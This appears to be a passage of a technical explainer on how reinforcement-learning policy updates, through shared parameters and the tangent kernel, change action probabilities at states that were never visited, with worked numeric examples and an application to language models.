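# How policy updates change action probabilities at states never visited

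## Policies, visited states and shared parameters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The agent can only train on situations it has been in. But if the same parameters compute the policy for all situations, as in a neural network, each training step also shifts the probabilities in situations the agent has never met. The agent needs this to cope with anything new, but it also means that behaviour can change in situations where nobody collected data or checked the result.

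### The basic terms

A state describes the situation in which the agent has to choose, and an action is one of the choices. For a warehouse robot at a junction, "carrying a parcel, loading dock to the left" is a state and "turn left" is an action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes deterministic policies, which pick one action per state, from stochastic ones, which give each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A stochastic policy might have the robot turn left or right at this junction with probability 0.5 each.

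After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The return is the sum of the rewards from time $t$ onwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less: $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ If the robot earns nothing for two steps and then 1 for a delivery, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the return 0.81.

The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much higher its expected return is than the policy's average in that state. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under the policy. Suppose a robot turns left half the time and right half the time, with an average return of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Then $V$ is 0.5, the advantage of left is +0.3 and the advantage of right is −0.3.

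A policy network typically computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Logits of 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and logits of 1 and 0 give about 0.73 and 0.27. Since the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of at least one other.

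### The REINFORCE update

The simplest policy gradient method is REINFORCE, which goes back to work by Ronald Williams in 1987. The agent acts under its current policy for an episode and records the states, actions and rewards. For each recorded step, the algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

For each sampled action, the parameters change by the learning rate $\alpha$ times the return $G$ that followed the action times the gradient of the action's log-probability. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which that log-probability rises fastest, so a positive return makes the action more probable and a negative return makes it less probable. In *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021) sum these terms over the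 steps of an episode to get the update for the whole episode.

Plain REINFORCE makes an action more probable whenever its return is positive, so a return of 0.2 reinforces the action even where 0.5 is normal. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average return, to get an estimate of the advantage. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) explain why this is valid. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own actions, so subtracting a number that does not depend on the sampled action does not change the expected update, and it can make individual updates less noisy.

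The samples of the state $s$ in the formula are simply the states that the agent passes through while acting under the current policy (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). A visited state is one that occurred in the data for at least one update, and an unvisited state is one that never occurred. The policy largely determines which states are visited, since an agent that never turns right never reaches the states to the right.

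### One row per state, or one set of parameters for all

The oldest way to store a policy is a table with a row for each state and a logit for each action. Suppose the robot is at junction A, where both logits are 0. It samples "left" and collects a return of 1. The learning rate is 1, which is far too large in practice but keeps the arithmetic short. With a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is one minus the action's probability for the sampled action's logit, and minus the action's probability for any other logit in the row. The two logits therefore move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of left rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The gradient for every logit in the other rows is zero.

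*Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) gives the expected version of this update. The entry for state $s$ and action $a$ changes in proportion to

$$d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the weight of the state in the update. If the agent never reaches the state, $d(s)$ is zero and so is the change, however large the advantage might be. A table is thus perfectly predictable at unvisited states, and perfectly useless there: the row still holds whatever numbers it held at the start. François-Lavet and colleagues describe the corresponding limit for Q-learning, a method that learns the values $Q(s,a)$ and derives the policy from them. Its table version provably converges if the agent keeps sampling all actions in all states, a condition that is hopeless when a state is a camera image.

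The alternative is function approximation, which computes the policy from parameters shared by all states. In a small example, two numbers describe each junction. The first is 1 if the robot carries a parcel and 0 if not, and the second is +1 if the dock is to the left and −1 if it is to the right. The policy has two weights, one per number. The logit for "left" is the weighted sum of the two numbers, and the logit for "right" stays at 0. Both weights start at zero, so the probability of "left" starts at 0.50 at every junction. The same single update at junction A, with the same return and learning rate, moves each weight to 0.5.

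| Junction | Description | Probability of left before | After, with a table | After, with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (visited) | parcel, dock left | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B (unvisited) | no parcel, dock left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C (unvisited) | parcel, dock right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D (unvisited) | no parcel, dock right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

At junction A the two policies are indistinguishable. Elsewhere they differ, and the shared weights produce every kind of result at once. At B the robot has become more likely to turn left. At D it has become less likely to, on the strength of a reward it earned somewhere else for turning left. At C nothing has happened, but only because the two weights pull in opposite directions and cancel. (The quantity that decides all this is the overlap between the description of A and that of the other junction, the simplest instance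 of what the literature calls a tangent kernel.)

At C the robot holds a parcel and the dock is to the right, so it should turn right, but the update did not make that more likely. At D it is now more likely to turn towards the dock with nothing to deliver, which may be harmless or may waste its battery. The robot received no reward that showed whether these changes were good. The numbers in the last column result from how the designer chose to describe junctions. With the same data from A, a description with a separate 0-or-1 entry for each junction would have turned the shared weights back into a table and left B, C and D unchanged.

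Sharing parameters across states can also make a policy worse. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) constructs an example in which a single parameter sets the policy in every state. Action $a_1$ is the best choice for both immediate and long-run reward. Under the update rule that the paper criticises, one state pushes the parameter towards $a_1$, but another pushes it the opposite way twice as hard, so the policy converges to always choosing the wrong action. This happens mainly because the rule ignores how the distribution of states changes, but sharing also contributes, since with one row per state, the push from one state could not have overwritten the other's row. Some sharing of this kind comes with any function approximator, so the example is less contrived than it looks. François-Lavet and colleagues report a related problem in Q-learning with neural networks, where generalisation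 and extrapolation can build up large errors in various parts of the state-action space.

### Unvisited, out of batch, or merely unsampled

Writers on this subject often run together three situations that call for separate treatment.

An unvisited state has never contributed to an update, so the policy's action probabilities there depend only on its initial parameters and on spillover from updates at visited states. If that spillover makes the policy worse at the unvisited state, no reward received there has corrected it.

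An out-of-batch state is absent from the data used for one particular update, but may well have been in the data for earlier ones. Almost every state is out-of-batch at any given update. Many deep reinforcement learning agents keep a memory of past steps and train on small random batches from it. With a million steps in memory and batches of 32, any given step is left out of more than 99.99% of the updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the word "churn" for the changes in a network's outputs at states outside the batch. It defines churn as the difference between the real network after an update and a virtual network whose outputs change in the same way at the batch states but stay fixed at all others. If an update makes the outputs worse at an out-of-batch state, a later batch that contains the state can correct them. This can't happen for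 an unvisited state, because no batch ever contains it.

The mathematics of a single update is the same whether a state is missing from the current batch or has never been visited, which is probably why the two cases get confused. Varga and colleagues describe their result as being about "unvisited states", but their theorem requires only that the state be missing from the current episode's batch. But the histories differ, so measurements of churn at states the agent visits regularly are only indirect evidence about states it has never visited.

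An unsampled action is one that the agent has never tried at a state it has visited. Even in a table, an update can change this action's probability, because softmax makes the probabilities in each row sum to 1. When the robot sampled "left" at junction A, the probability of "right" fell from 0.50 to 0.27, although the robot had never turned right there. In a table, this effect is easy to compute and stays within the row. With shared parameters, it combines with spillover between actions, so a reward for one action can also raise the score of a similar action that the agent has not tried.

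### The same terms for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Han and Hu give the standard translation into reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. The next state is just the old state with the new token added. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, when the whole response is scored. For example, if the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" and the model has written "The answer is", the state is the prompt plus those three words, "56" is a possible action (if it is a single token), and a checker might award 1 at the end.

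*Hista and Numca* (2026) counts the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, as part of the state, along with what the user types. The same question under different system prompts is therefore a different state.

Some researchers define actions as larger units than single tokens. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a variant in which each action is a whole reasoning step, so the set of actions is infinite rather than a finite vocabulary. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable training of language models, presents both the token-level view and a response-level view, in which the state is the prompt alone, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. The choice of view can change which of the cases above applies, even when the network and the update are identical. For example, if the model could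 have given a certain answer to a training prompt but never did, that answer is an unsampled action at a visited state in the response-level view, but in the token-level view it passes through unvisited states once its opening tokens no longer match those of any sampled response.

At the token level, nearly all states are unvisited, and no amount of training can change that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, while a training run that sampled a billion responses of a thousand tokens each would visit at most $10^{12}$ states. Almost all of those sequences are gibberish, but there are still far too many plausible ones to visit. If the model had an average of only 1.5 plausible options per token, a single prompt would branch into about $10^{35}$ continuations after 200 tokens. The only state that reliably recurs is the prompt itself, which every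 response sampled for it shares. Once two responses diverge, they have no further states in common. People who use the finished model mostly type prompts that were not in the training set, so the model starts from an unvisited state.

For the question of what reinforcement learning changed, a state counts as unvisited if no reinforcement learning batch contained it, even if the same text appeared in the language model's pretraining data. The definition is strict, so even an extra comma makes a new state. Many unvisited states are therefore near-copies of visited ones, and a network is very unlikely to treat them as unrelated. Others, such as a request in another language or an instruction to operate a piece of software, may have little in common with anything in the training prompts.

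When a policy is stored in a table, an update never changes the action probabilities at an unvisited state. When states share parameters, an update can change them, which raises three questions. When can we predict the change? When is it a change that the people training the system would want? And can we rely on it at a state where the agent has to act correctly on its first visit?

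## How one update moves the probabilities at a state that was not sampled

Anyone who has the network's parameters and the batch can predict, to a good approximation, how a single small update will change the policy at a state outside the batch. The calculation uses the state as the network would receive it, but no data collected there.

### From the parameters to the probabilities

Suppose a batch contains $n$ samples, each with a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and a return $G_i$, and that $s_0$ is a state outside the batch. Summed over the batch, the REINFORCE update is

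$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The parameters influence each of these log-probabilities only through the logits at $s_i$. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into a part for the network and a part for the softmax. Write $z(s)$ for the logits at state $s$, and $J(s)$ for the matrix of their derivatives, with one row per action and one column per parameter. Then

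$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i) = J(s_i)^\top \big(e_{a_i} - \pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\big)$$

where $e_{a_i}$ is a list with a 1 for the sampled action and a 0 for every other action. At junction A in the warehouse, the difference in the brackets was (0.5, −0.5).

When the parameters change a little, each logit at $s_0$ changes by roughly the sum, over all parameters, of its derivative times the parameter's change. In matrix form, $\Delta z(s_0) \approx J(s_0)\,\Delta\theta$. Inserting the parameter change gives

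$$\Delta z(s_0) \approx \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(s_0)\,J(s_i)^\top \big(e_{a_i} - \pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\big)\, G_i$$

The product $K(s_0, s_i) = J(s_0)\,J(s_i)^\top$ is the tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot et al., 2018) introduced it to describe how neural networks change during training, but any function approximator has one (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021).

It remains to turn changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Under softmax, $\log \pi(a \mid s_0)$ equals the logit of $a$ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. That logarithm changes by the average of the logit changes, weighted by the policy's current probabilities. Each log-probability therefore changes by its own logit's change minus this average. Subtracting the average amounts to multiplying by the matrix $I - \mathbf{1}\pi(\cdot \mid s_0)^\top$, where $I$ is the identity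 matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The result is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid s_0) = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \underbrace{\big(I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_0)^\top\big)}_{\text{softmax correction}} \; \underbrace{K(s_0, s_i)}_{\text{kernel}} \; \underbrace{\big(e_{a_i} - \pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\big)}_{\text{action minus probabilities}} \; G_i \; + \; O(\alpha^2)$$

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives the same expression for supervised classification, where a correct label replaces the sampled action and there is no return. Ren traces the three-factor form to a 2022 paper written with Guo and Sutherland. Ren and Sutherland extended it to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). They write the formula with a minus sign because they start from a loss, which training lowers, so their last factor is the probabilities minus the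 label. Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward-based version.

### What each factor does

Read from right to left, the formula traces the influence of the sample on $s_0$. The return determines whether the update favours or disfavours the sampled action, and how strongly. The sampled action minus the current probabilities is the push on the logits at the sampled state. It is large if the policy gave the action a low probability, and close to zero if the policy was nearly certain to choose it. Ren compares this factor to a force in mechanics.

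The kernel converts the push at the sampled state into a movement of the logits at $s_0$. It has one entry for each pair of actions, and the entry for $a$ and $b$ gives the movement of $a$'s logit at $s_0$ per unit of push on $b$'s logit at $s_i$. If the logits at the two states depend on separate parameters, as in a table, all entries are zero. Ren reasonably describes the kernel as a similarity measure specific to the model, but the similarity is between gradients and may not match how alike the two states look to a person.

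The softmax correction is needed because action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If an update raises all the logits at $s_0$ by the same amount, no probability changes. An action's probability can also fall when its logit rises. Suppose three actions at $s_0$ have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update raises their logits by 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The probability-weighted average of these changes is 0.14, so to first order the log-probability of the first action changes by 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04.

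The $O(\alpha^2)$ terms are the error from approximating curved functions as straight lines. This error grows with the square of the parameter change, which is proportional to the learning rate. Ren argues that the error stays small in practice because the gap between probabilities and label is bounded and practitioners commonly cap the length of the gradient. In reinforcement learning, the update is also multiplied by the return, which softmax does not bound, so the learning rate times the return must be small. Tomihari assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and regards the error as negligible for language models, because their reinforcement learning uses low learning rates and capped gradients. This claim covers only one step, and Ren concedes that higher-order terms can matter over a long run.

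For a language model, each token of each sampled response adds its own term to the sum. In Tomihari's formula, every token in a response gets the same reward, from which the training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A high-scoring response of 500 tokens therefore adds 500 terms with the same weight, including terms for tokens that did not affect the score.

The full kernel is infeasible to compute for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 7 billion parameters, where $J(s)$ alone has $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximate it for this reason in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests. To measure how one update changes the probabilities at one prompt, one can apply the update to a copy of the model and compare the probabilities before and after. The formula is more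 useful for explaining why they changed as they did.

### A worked example with five states

The arithmetic fits on a page if the policy has two actions and three weights. Three numbers $\varphi$ describe each state, and the probability of action 1 is the logistic function of the weighted sum $w \cdot \varphi$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \varphi}}$$

Softmax gives this result when the logit of action 2 stays at 0. The weights start at $w = (0, 0, -11.51)$, so action 1 is very improbable in any state whose third number is well above zero.

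The agent visits only state V, with description (1, 0, 0). The logit there is 0 and the probability of action 1 is 0.50. The agent samples action 1 and receives a return of 1, and the learning rate is 1. The gradient of the log-probability is one minus the probability, times the description:

$$(1 - 0.5) \times (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0, 0)$$

The new weights are therefore (0.5, 0, −11.51). The logit at V is now 0.5, which gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.5}) = 0.62$.

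At every other state, the logit changes by 0.5 times the first number in the state's description. For example, U4 has the description (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its logit starts at $0.6 \times (-11.51) = -6.906$, which gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{6.906}) = 0.0010$. The update adds $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, which raises the logit to −6.506 and the probability to 0.0015.

The first-order formula gives nearly the same numbers without the new weights. The only non-zero entry of the kernel is the inner product of the two descriptions, $\varphi_0 \cdot \varphi$. Multiplying the change in log-probability by the current probability $p_0$ at the unvisited state gives the change in probability itself:

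$$\Delta p_0 \approx \alpha \, G \; p_0 (1 - p_0) \; (\varphi_0 \cdot \varphi) \; (1 - p)$$

For U1, this is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.100$, which predicts a probability of 0.600. The exact value is 0.599.

| State | Description | Kernel with V | Before | Predicted after one update | Actual after one update | When V reaches 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (visited) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.999 |
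| U1 (unvisited) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.996 |
| U2 (unvisited) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| U3 (unvisited) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.016 |
| U4 (unvisited) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.20 |

For the last column, the agent keeps returning to V, sampling action 1 and collecting a return of 1. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 0, 0), so only the first weight moves. A probability of 0.999 needs a logit of $\ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.907$, so the first weight has to reach 6.907. That takes about 1,000 updates, because the push $1 - p$ shrinks as the probability rises. The logit at U4 is then

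$$0.8 \times 6.907 - 6.906 = -1.381$$

which corresponds to a probability of $1/(1 + e^{1.381}) = 0.20$. Action 1 at U4 has gone from one chance in a thousand to one in five without a single sample there.

Suppose a designer had set the third weight to keep action 1 rare in states like U4, where it is dangerous. Training at V never changes that weight, which is still −11.51 at the end, so checking it alone would not reveal a problem. But action 1 has become more likely at U4, because the first weight also applies there and has grown large enough to offset most of the third weight's effect.

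### The theorem for REINFORCE

Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani gave a version of the formula for reinforcement learning in 2021, well before Tomihari. Theorem 4 of Varga and colleagues covers any state $s_0$ outside the current episode's batch. They state it in matrix form:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(\cdot \mid s_0)}{\partial e} = \vartheta(s_e, s_0)\; \Pi^{I}_e\; G_e$$

Here $e$ counts episodes, which the theorem treats as continuous time, and $s_e$ stands for the states in the batch. $G_e$ lists the returns, with the actual return in the place of the action taken at each step and a zero for each of the other actions. $\Pi^I_e$ is a diagonal matrix of inverse probabilities, $1/\pi(a \mid s)$. The kernel $\vartheta$ is an inner product of gradients, as before, but of the gradients of probabilities instead of logits. Written as a sum over the steps $k$ of the episode, the theorem reads

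$$\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s_0)}{\partial e} = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi(a_k \mid s_k) \; \frac{1}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)} \; G_k$$

In their proof, Varga and colleagues first derive the formula for the states in the batch, then add $s_0$ to the batch with a return of zero for every action. A sample with zero return contributes nothing to the update, so adding $s_0$ doesn't affect how the parameters change, but it gives the formula a row for $s_0$.

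The inverse probability appears because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. With softmax, it cancels because the gradient of a probability contains that probability as a factor. This removes even the factor of 1,000 for an action with a probability of 0.001. In the two-action example, the gradient is $p(1-p)\varphi$, and dividing by $p$ leaves $(1-p)\varphi$. The coefficient $1-p$ is therefore 0.999 for a sampled action with a probability of 0.001, about twice its value for an action with a probability of 0.5. The theorem and the logit formula agree on U1, where the probability kernel is $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05$, the inverse probability is 2, and the product is again 0.100.

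The two kernels behave differently over time, though. At V, the logit kernel of the state with itself is 1 throughout training, because the description never changes. The corresponding probability kernel is $(p(1-p))^2$, which starts at 0.0625 and has fallen to about one millionth by the time $p$ reaches 0.999. Somebody who computed the probability kernel once and used it for the whole run would be badly wrong even for this simple policy. The logit version avoids the problem by keeping the softmax in a separate factor. (In a neural network the logit kernel can drift too, which is a difficulty the example does not show.)

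Theorem 4 requires two assumptions. The first is that the policy gives every action it evaluates a probability above zero, because otherwise the inverse does not exist. Softmax guarantees this, apart from rounding error. The second, more demanding assumption is gradient flow, the limit in which the learning rate approaches zero and training becomes continuous. In that limit, the formula gives the exact rate at which the policy changes at each instant. For a real update, it is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the step.

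At a learning rate of 1, the prediction for U4 was too low by 0.00009. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error shrinks by a factor of more than a hundred, as expected for a remainder of order $\alpha^2$. The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate for larger updates. With a return of 10 at V instead of 1, the formula predicts a probability of $0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75$, while the real update gives 0.993. Varga and colleagues warn that when returns are large, the computed change can differ from the real one and learning can become unstable. The warning matters for their own method, which calculates artificial returns to make the policy meet constraints.

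### Sign, size, saturation and baselines

When there are two actions and a single output determines the difference between their logits, the change at $s_0$ has the same sign as the product of the return and the kernel. A positive return raised the probability of action 1 at U1 and lowered it at U3, and a negative return would have done the opposite. With more actions, the softmax correction can also affect the sign, and with more samples, the terms can reinforce or cancel each other.

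The formula does not include the reward at $s_0$, so whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the same action earns high reward at states with a positive kernel between them. A good choice of network makes this more likely.

Researchers often reduce the kernel matrix to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ren uses it for the relative strength of influence between examples, and Lu and colleagues treat the change at one prompt as roughly proportional to its kernel similarity with another. This is a reasonable way to rank how strongly states affect one another, but a norm is never negative. U1, with a kernel of 0.8, and a state with a kernel of −0.8 would get the same score, even though the same update moves their action probabilities in opposite directions.

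An update can have its largest effect at a state the agent has never visited. The example doesn't show this because all five descriptions have length 1, so no unvisited state's logit could have moved further than V's. An unvisited state with description (2, 0, 0) has a kernel of 2 with V, and the first update would have raised the probability there from 0.50 to 0.73, compared with 0.62 at V.

Saturation enters the formula in two places. At the sampled state, the update shrinks as the sampled action's probability approaches 1. At $s_0$, the factor $p_0(1-p_0)$ keeps the change in probability small while $p_0$ is near 0 or 1. For example, the first update moved the logits at U1 and U4 by the same 0.4, but the probability of action 1 rose by 0.099 at U1 and only by 0.0005 at U4. That small rise still made action 1 almost 50% more likely at U4. Log-probabilities are therefore better for monitoring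 rare behaviour, because they show such a shift long before the behaviour turns up in a sample of ordinary size.

Late in training, an update can instead barely change the probability at V while changing it substantially at U4. Raising the probability at V from 0.999 to 0.9999 requires a logit of 9.21 and makes no practical difference to the agent's behavior there. At U4, the logit rises to $0.8 \times 9.21 - 6.906 = 0.46$ and the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.61. This takes roughly 9,000 further updates at the same learning rate, so a training run might well stop earlier. Still, a flat curve at the visited states is poor evidence that the policy has stopped changing elsewhere.

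A baseline changes individual updates but not the expected update, so the expected first-order change at $s_0$ stays the same. Suppose both actions at V always earn 1, so there is nothing to learn. Plain REINFORCE moves U1 to 0.60 if the agent samples action 1 and to 0.40 if it samples action 2. With a baseline of 1, no probabilities change in either case. This matters especially at unvisited states, where chance changes can accumulate without any reward to correct them.

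In the example, a baseline would also change the number of updates needed to bring the probability at V to 0.999, but the final probability at U4 would still be 0.20. Every update at V moves the weights along (1, 0, 0), so the logit at U4 moves 0.8 times as far as the logit at V. The final probability at U4 therefore depends on the two states' descriptions and on how far training moved the logit at V.

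### How the optimiser changes the kernel

So far, each parameter has moved in proportion to its gradient. Most optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, do something more elaborate. If an optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ before taking the step, the kernel in the formula becomes

$$K_P(s_0, s_i) = J(s_0)\, P\, J(s_i)^\top$$

and the other factors stay as they were. The matrix $P$ is called a preconditioner. Two people can train the same network on the same samples and get different changes at an unvisited state because they chose different optimisers.

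Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix as the preconditioner. The Fisher matrix is the average of $\nabla \log \pi \, \nabla \log \pi^\top$ over the states and actions that occur under the current policy, and it measures how much the policy at those states changes when the parameters move in a given direction. Multiplying by its inverse lengthens the step in directions that barely affect the policy at the visited states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting direction as invariant to reparameterisation. Unlike the ordinary kernel, it does not depend on choices such as the units of the weights.

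With a softmax table, Kakade's natural gradient stops weighting each state's update by how often the agent visits that state. In a problem with two states, the ordinary gradient reinforced staying in one state until the share of time spent in the other had dropped from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$, and learning in that second state nearly stopped. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. A state that the agent never visits gains nothing from this change, because both its gradient and its entries in the Fisher matrix are zero.

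When states share parameters, Kakade's Theorem 3 gives a helpful reading of what happens at $s_0$. After one step with learning rate $\alpha$,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s_0) = \pi(a \mid s_0)\,\big(1 + \alpha f(s_0, a)\big) + O(\alpha^2)$$

where $f$ is a linear model, with $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ as its inputs, fitted by least squares to the values $Q(s,a)$ at the visited states. At an unvisited state, the natural gradient thus changes the policy according to an extrapolated estimate of which actions are good there. The estimate deserves as much trust as any other linear extrapolation beyond the data.

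Sometimes the data do not determine the extrapolation. In the worked example, the Fisher matrix computed from V has 0.25 in its first diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else, so it has no inverse. The natural gradient should solve $F x = (0.5, 0, 0)$, but both (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) are solutions. The two steps have the same effect at V, but at U2 the first leaves the probability at 0.50 and the second raises it to 0.73. In the simulations, Kakade added about 0.001 to the diagonal to keep the matrix invertible, which in this example gives (1.99, 0, 0). This choice is sensible, but the added term depends on the parameterisation, and it determines the step in directions that the visited states do not constrain.

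Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) treats such methods as giving each parameter its own learning rate, which changes the kernel that governs the predictions. In the formula above, $P$ becomes a diagonal matrix. *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) writes out this kernel for networks that solve physical equations. Its definition leaves out momentum, the running average of past gradients that Adam also uses, so it captures only part of Adam's update.

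*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) replaces Adam with a simpler rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount. The rule resembles Adam early in training, when the scale of the gradients hardly matters, and it fine-tuned language models about as well as Adam in the paper's experiments. The rule's kernel combines the ordinary gradient at $s_0$ with the signs of the gradient at the sampled state, so it is no longer symmetric.

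With the ordinary kernel, training at U1 does not affect U3, and training at U3 does not affect U1. With a sign-based step, each affects the other, but in opposite directions. If the agent trains at U1 instead of V, from the original weights, and again samples action 1 with a return of 1, the ordinary gradient changes the weights by (0.4, 0.3, 0). The effects of these changes on the logit at U3 cancel, so the probability there stays at 0.50. A sign-based step of size 0.35 changes the weights by (0.35, 0.35, 0). This raises the logit at U1 by 0.49, almost the same as the previous 0.50, but it also raises the logit at U3 by 0.07, and the probability there rises to 0.52. If the agent trains at U3 instead, the signs of the gradient are minus and plus, and the sign-based step lowers the logit at U1 by 0.07, making the action less likely there.

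Under Adam, the update is also no longer a sum of separate contributions from each sample. If one sample has a gradient of 0.4 for some parameter and another has −0.1, their sum is positive and the sign rule moves the parameter up by a full step. Applied to each sample separately, the rule would give two steps that cancel. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) shows that very wide networks can still train in a kernel-like way under Adam, but only with what it calls a nonlinear notion of kernel. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* cites related work by Yang and Littwin, which found that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches. Adam also keeps a running average of earlier gradients, so part of the change at $s_0$ in each update comes from samples in earlier batches.

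The relation $\Delta z(s_0) \approx J(s_0)\,\Delta\theta$ holds for small steps under any optimiser, since it does not depend on how the step was computed. With Adam, one can still predict the change at any state once the step is known, but splitting that change into contributions from individual samples becomes difficult.

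## What sets the kernel in a neural network, and how well it predicts

In the worked examples so far, the kernel between two states was the inner product of their descriptions, which a designer fixed in advance. A neural network computes its own internal descriptions, and training changes the parameters that produce them, so the kernel can change during training. This hardly matters for a single small update, but predicting the effect of a thousand updates from the starting kernel requires the kernel to stay roughly the same.

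### Why width keeps the kernel still

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the tangent kernel of a fully connected network stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A small network shows why. It has $m$ hidden units, and its logit for action 1 at a state with description $x$ is

$$z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \,(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $w_j$ holds the input weights of unit $j$ and $a_j$ is its output weight. The logit for action 2 stays at 0. Taking the gradients gives the kernel

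$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[ a_j^2 \,(x \cdot x') + (w_j \cdot x)(w_j \cdot x') \Big]$$

The kernel depends on the weights, so it changes when they do. But the logit sums contributions from all $m$ units, so in a wide network it can change a lot while each weight barely changes, and then the kernel barely changes either.

Suppose the agent visits only state V, described by (1, 0), and not state U, described by (0.6, 0.8). All units start with input weights (0, 1). Their output weights are +1 or −1, in proportions that make the starting logit at U 0.8 for every width (with 100 units, 55 are positive and 45 negative). The starting kernel is 1 between V and itself and 0.6 between V and U. If the kernel stayed constant, the logit at U would move 0.6 times as far as the logit at V. Training at V in very small steps until its logit rises from 0 to 2 would then raise the logit at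 U by 1.20.

| Hidden units | Largest change in any weight | Kernel of V with itself, start and end | Predicted rise at U | Actual rise at U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 and 4.12 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1 and 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 and 1.001 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With one unit the prediction is badly off because the kernel between V and U grew by a larger factor than the kernel of V with itself. The ratio of the first to the second rose from 0.6 to 0.84, so later updates at V affected U more strongly than early ones did. The kernel of V with itself quadrupled, but that alone would only have made learning faster.

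The same tension exists in real networks, which have more layers and nonlinear activation functions. When the kernel stays nearly constant during training, the network is in the kernel regime, often called the "lazy" regime. The opposite is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change to suit the task. Width is only one of the factors that determine which occurs. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that the kernel regime typically occurs in very large networks with large starting weights, and that it cannot account for how well practical networks generalise.

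### Similar features and similar feature gradients

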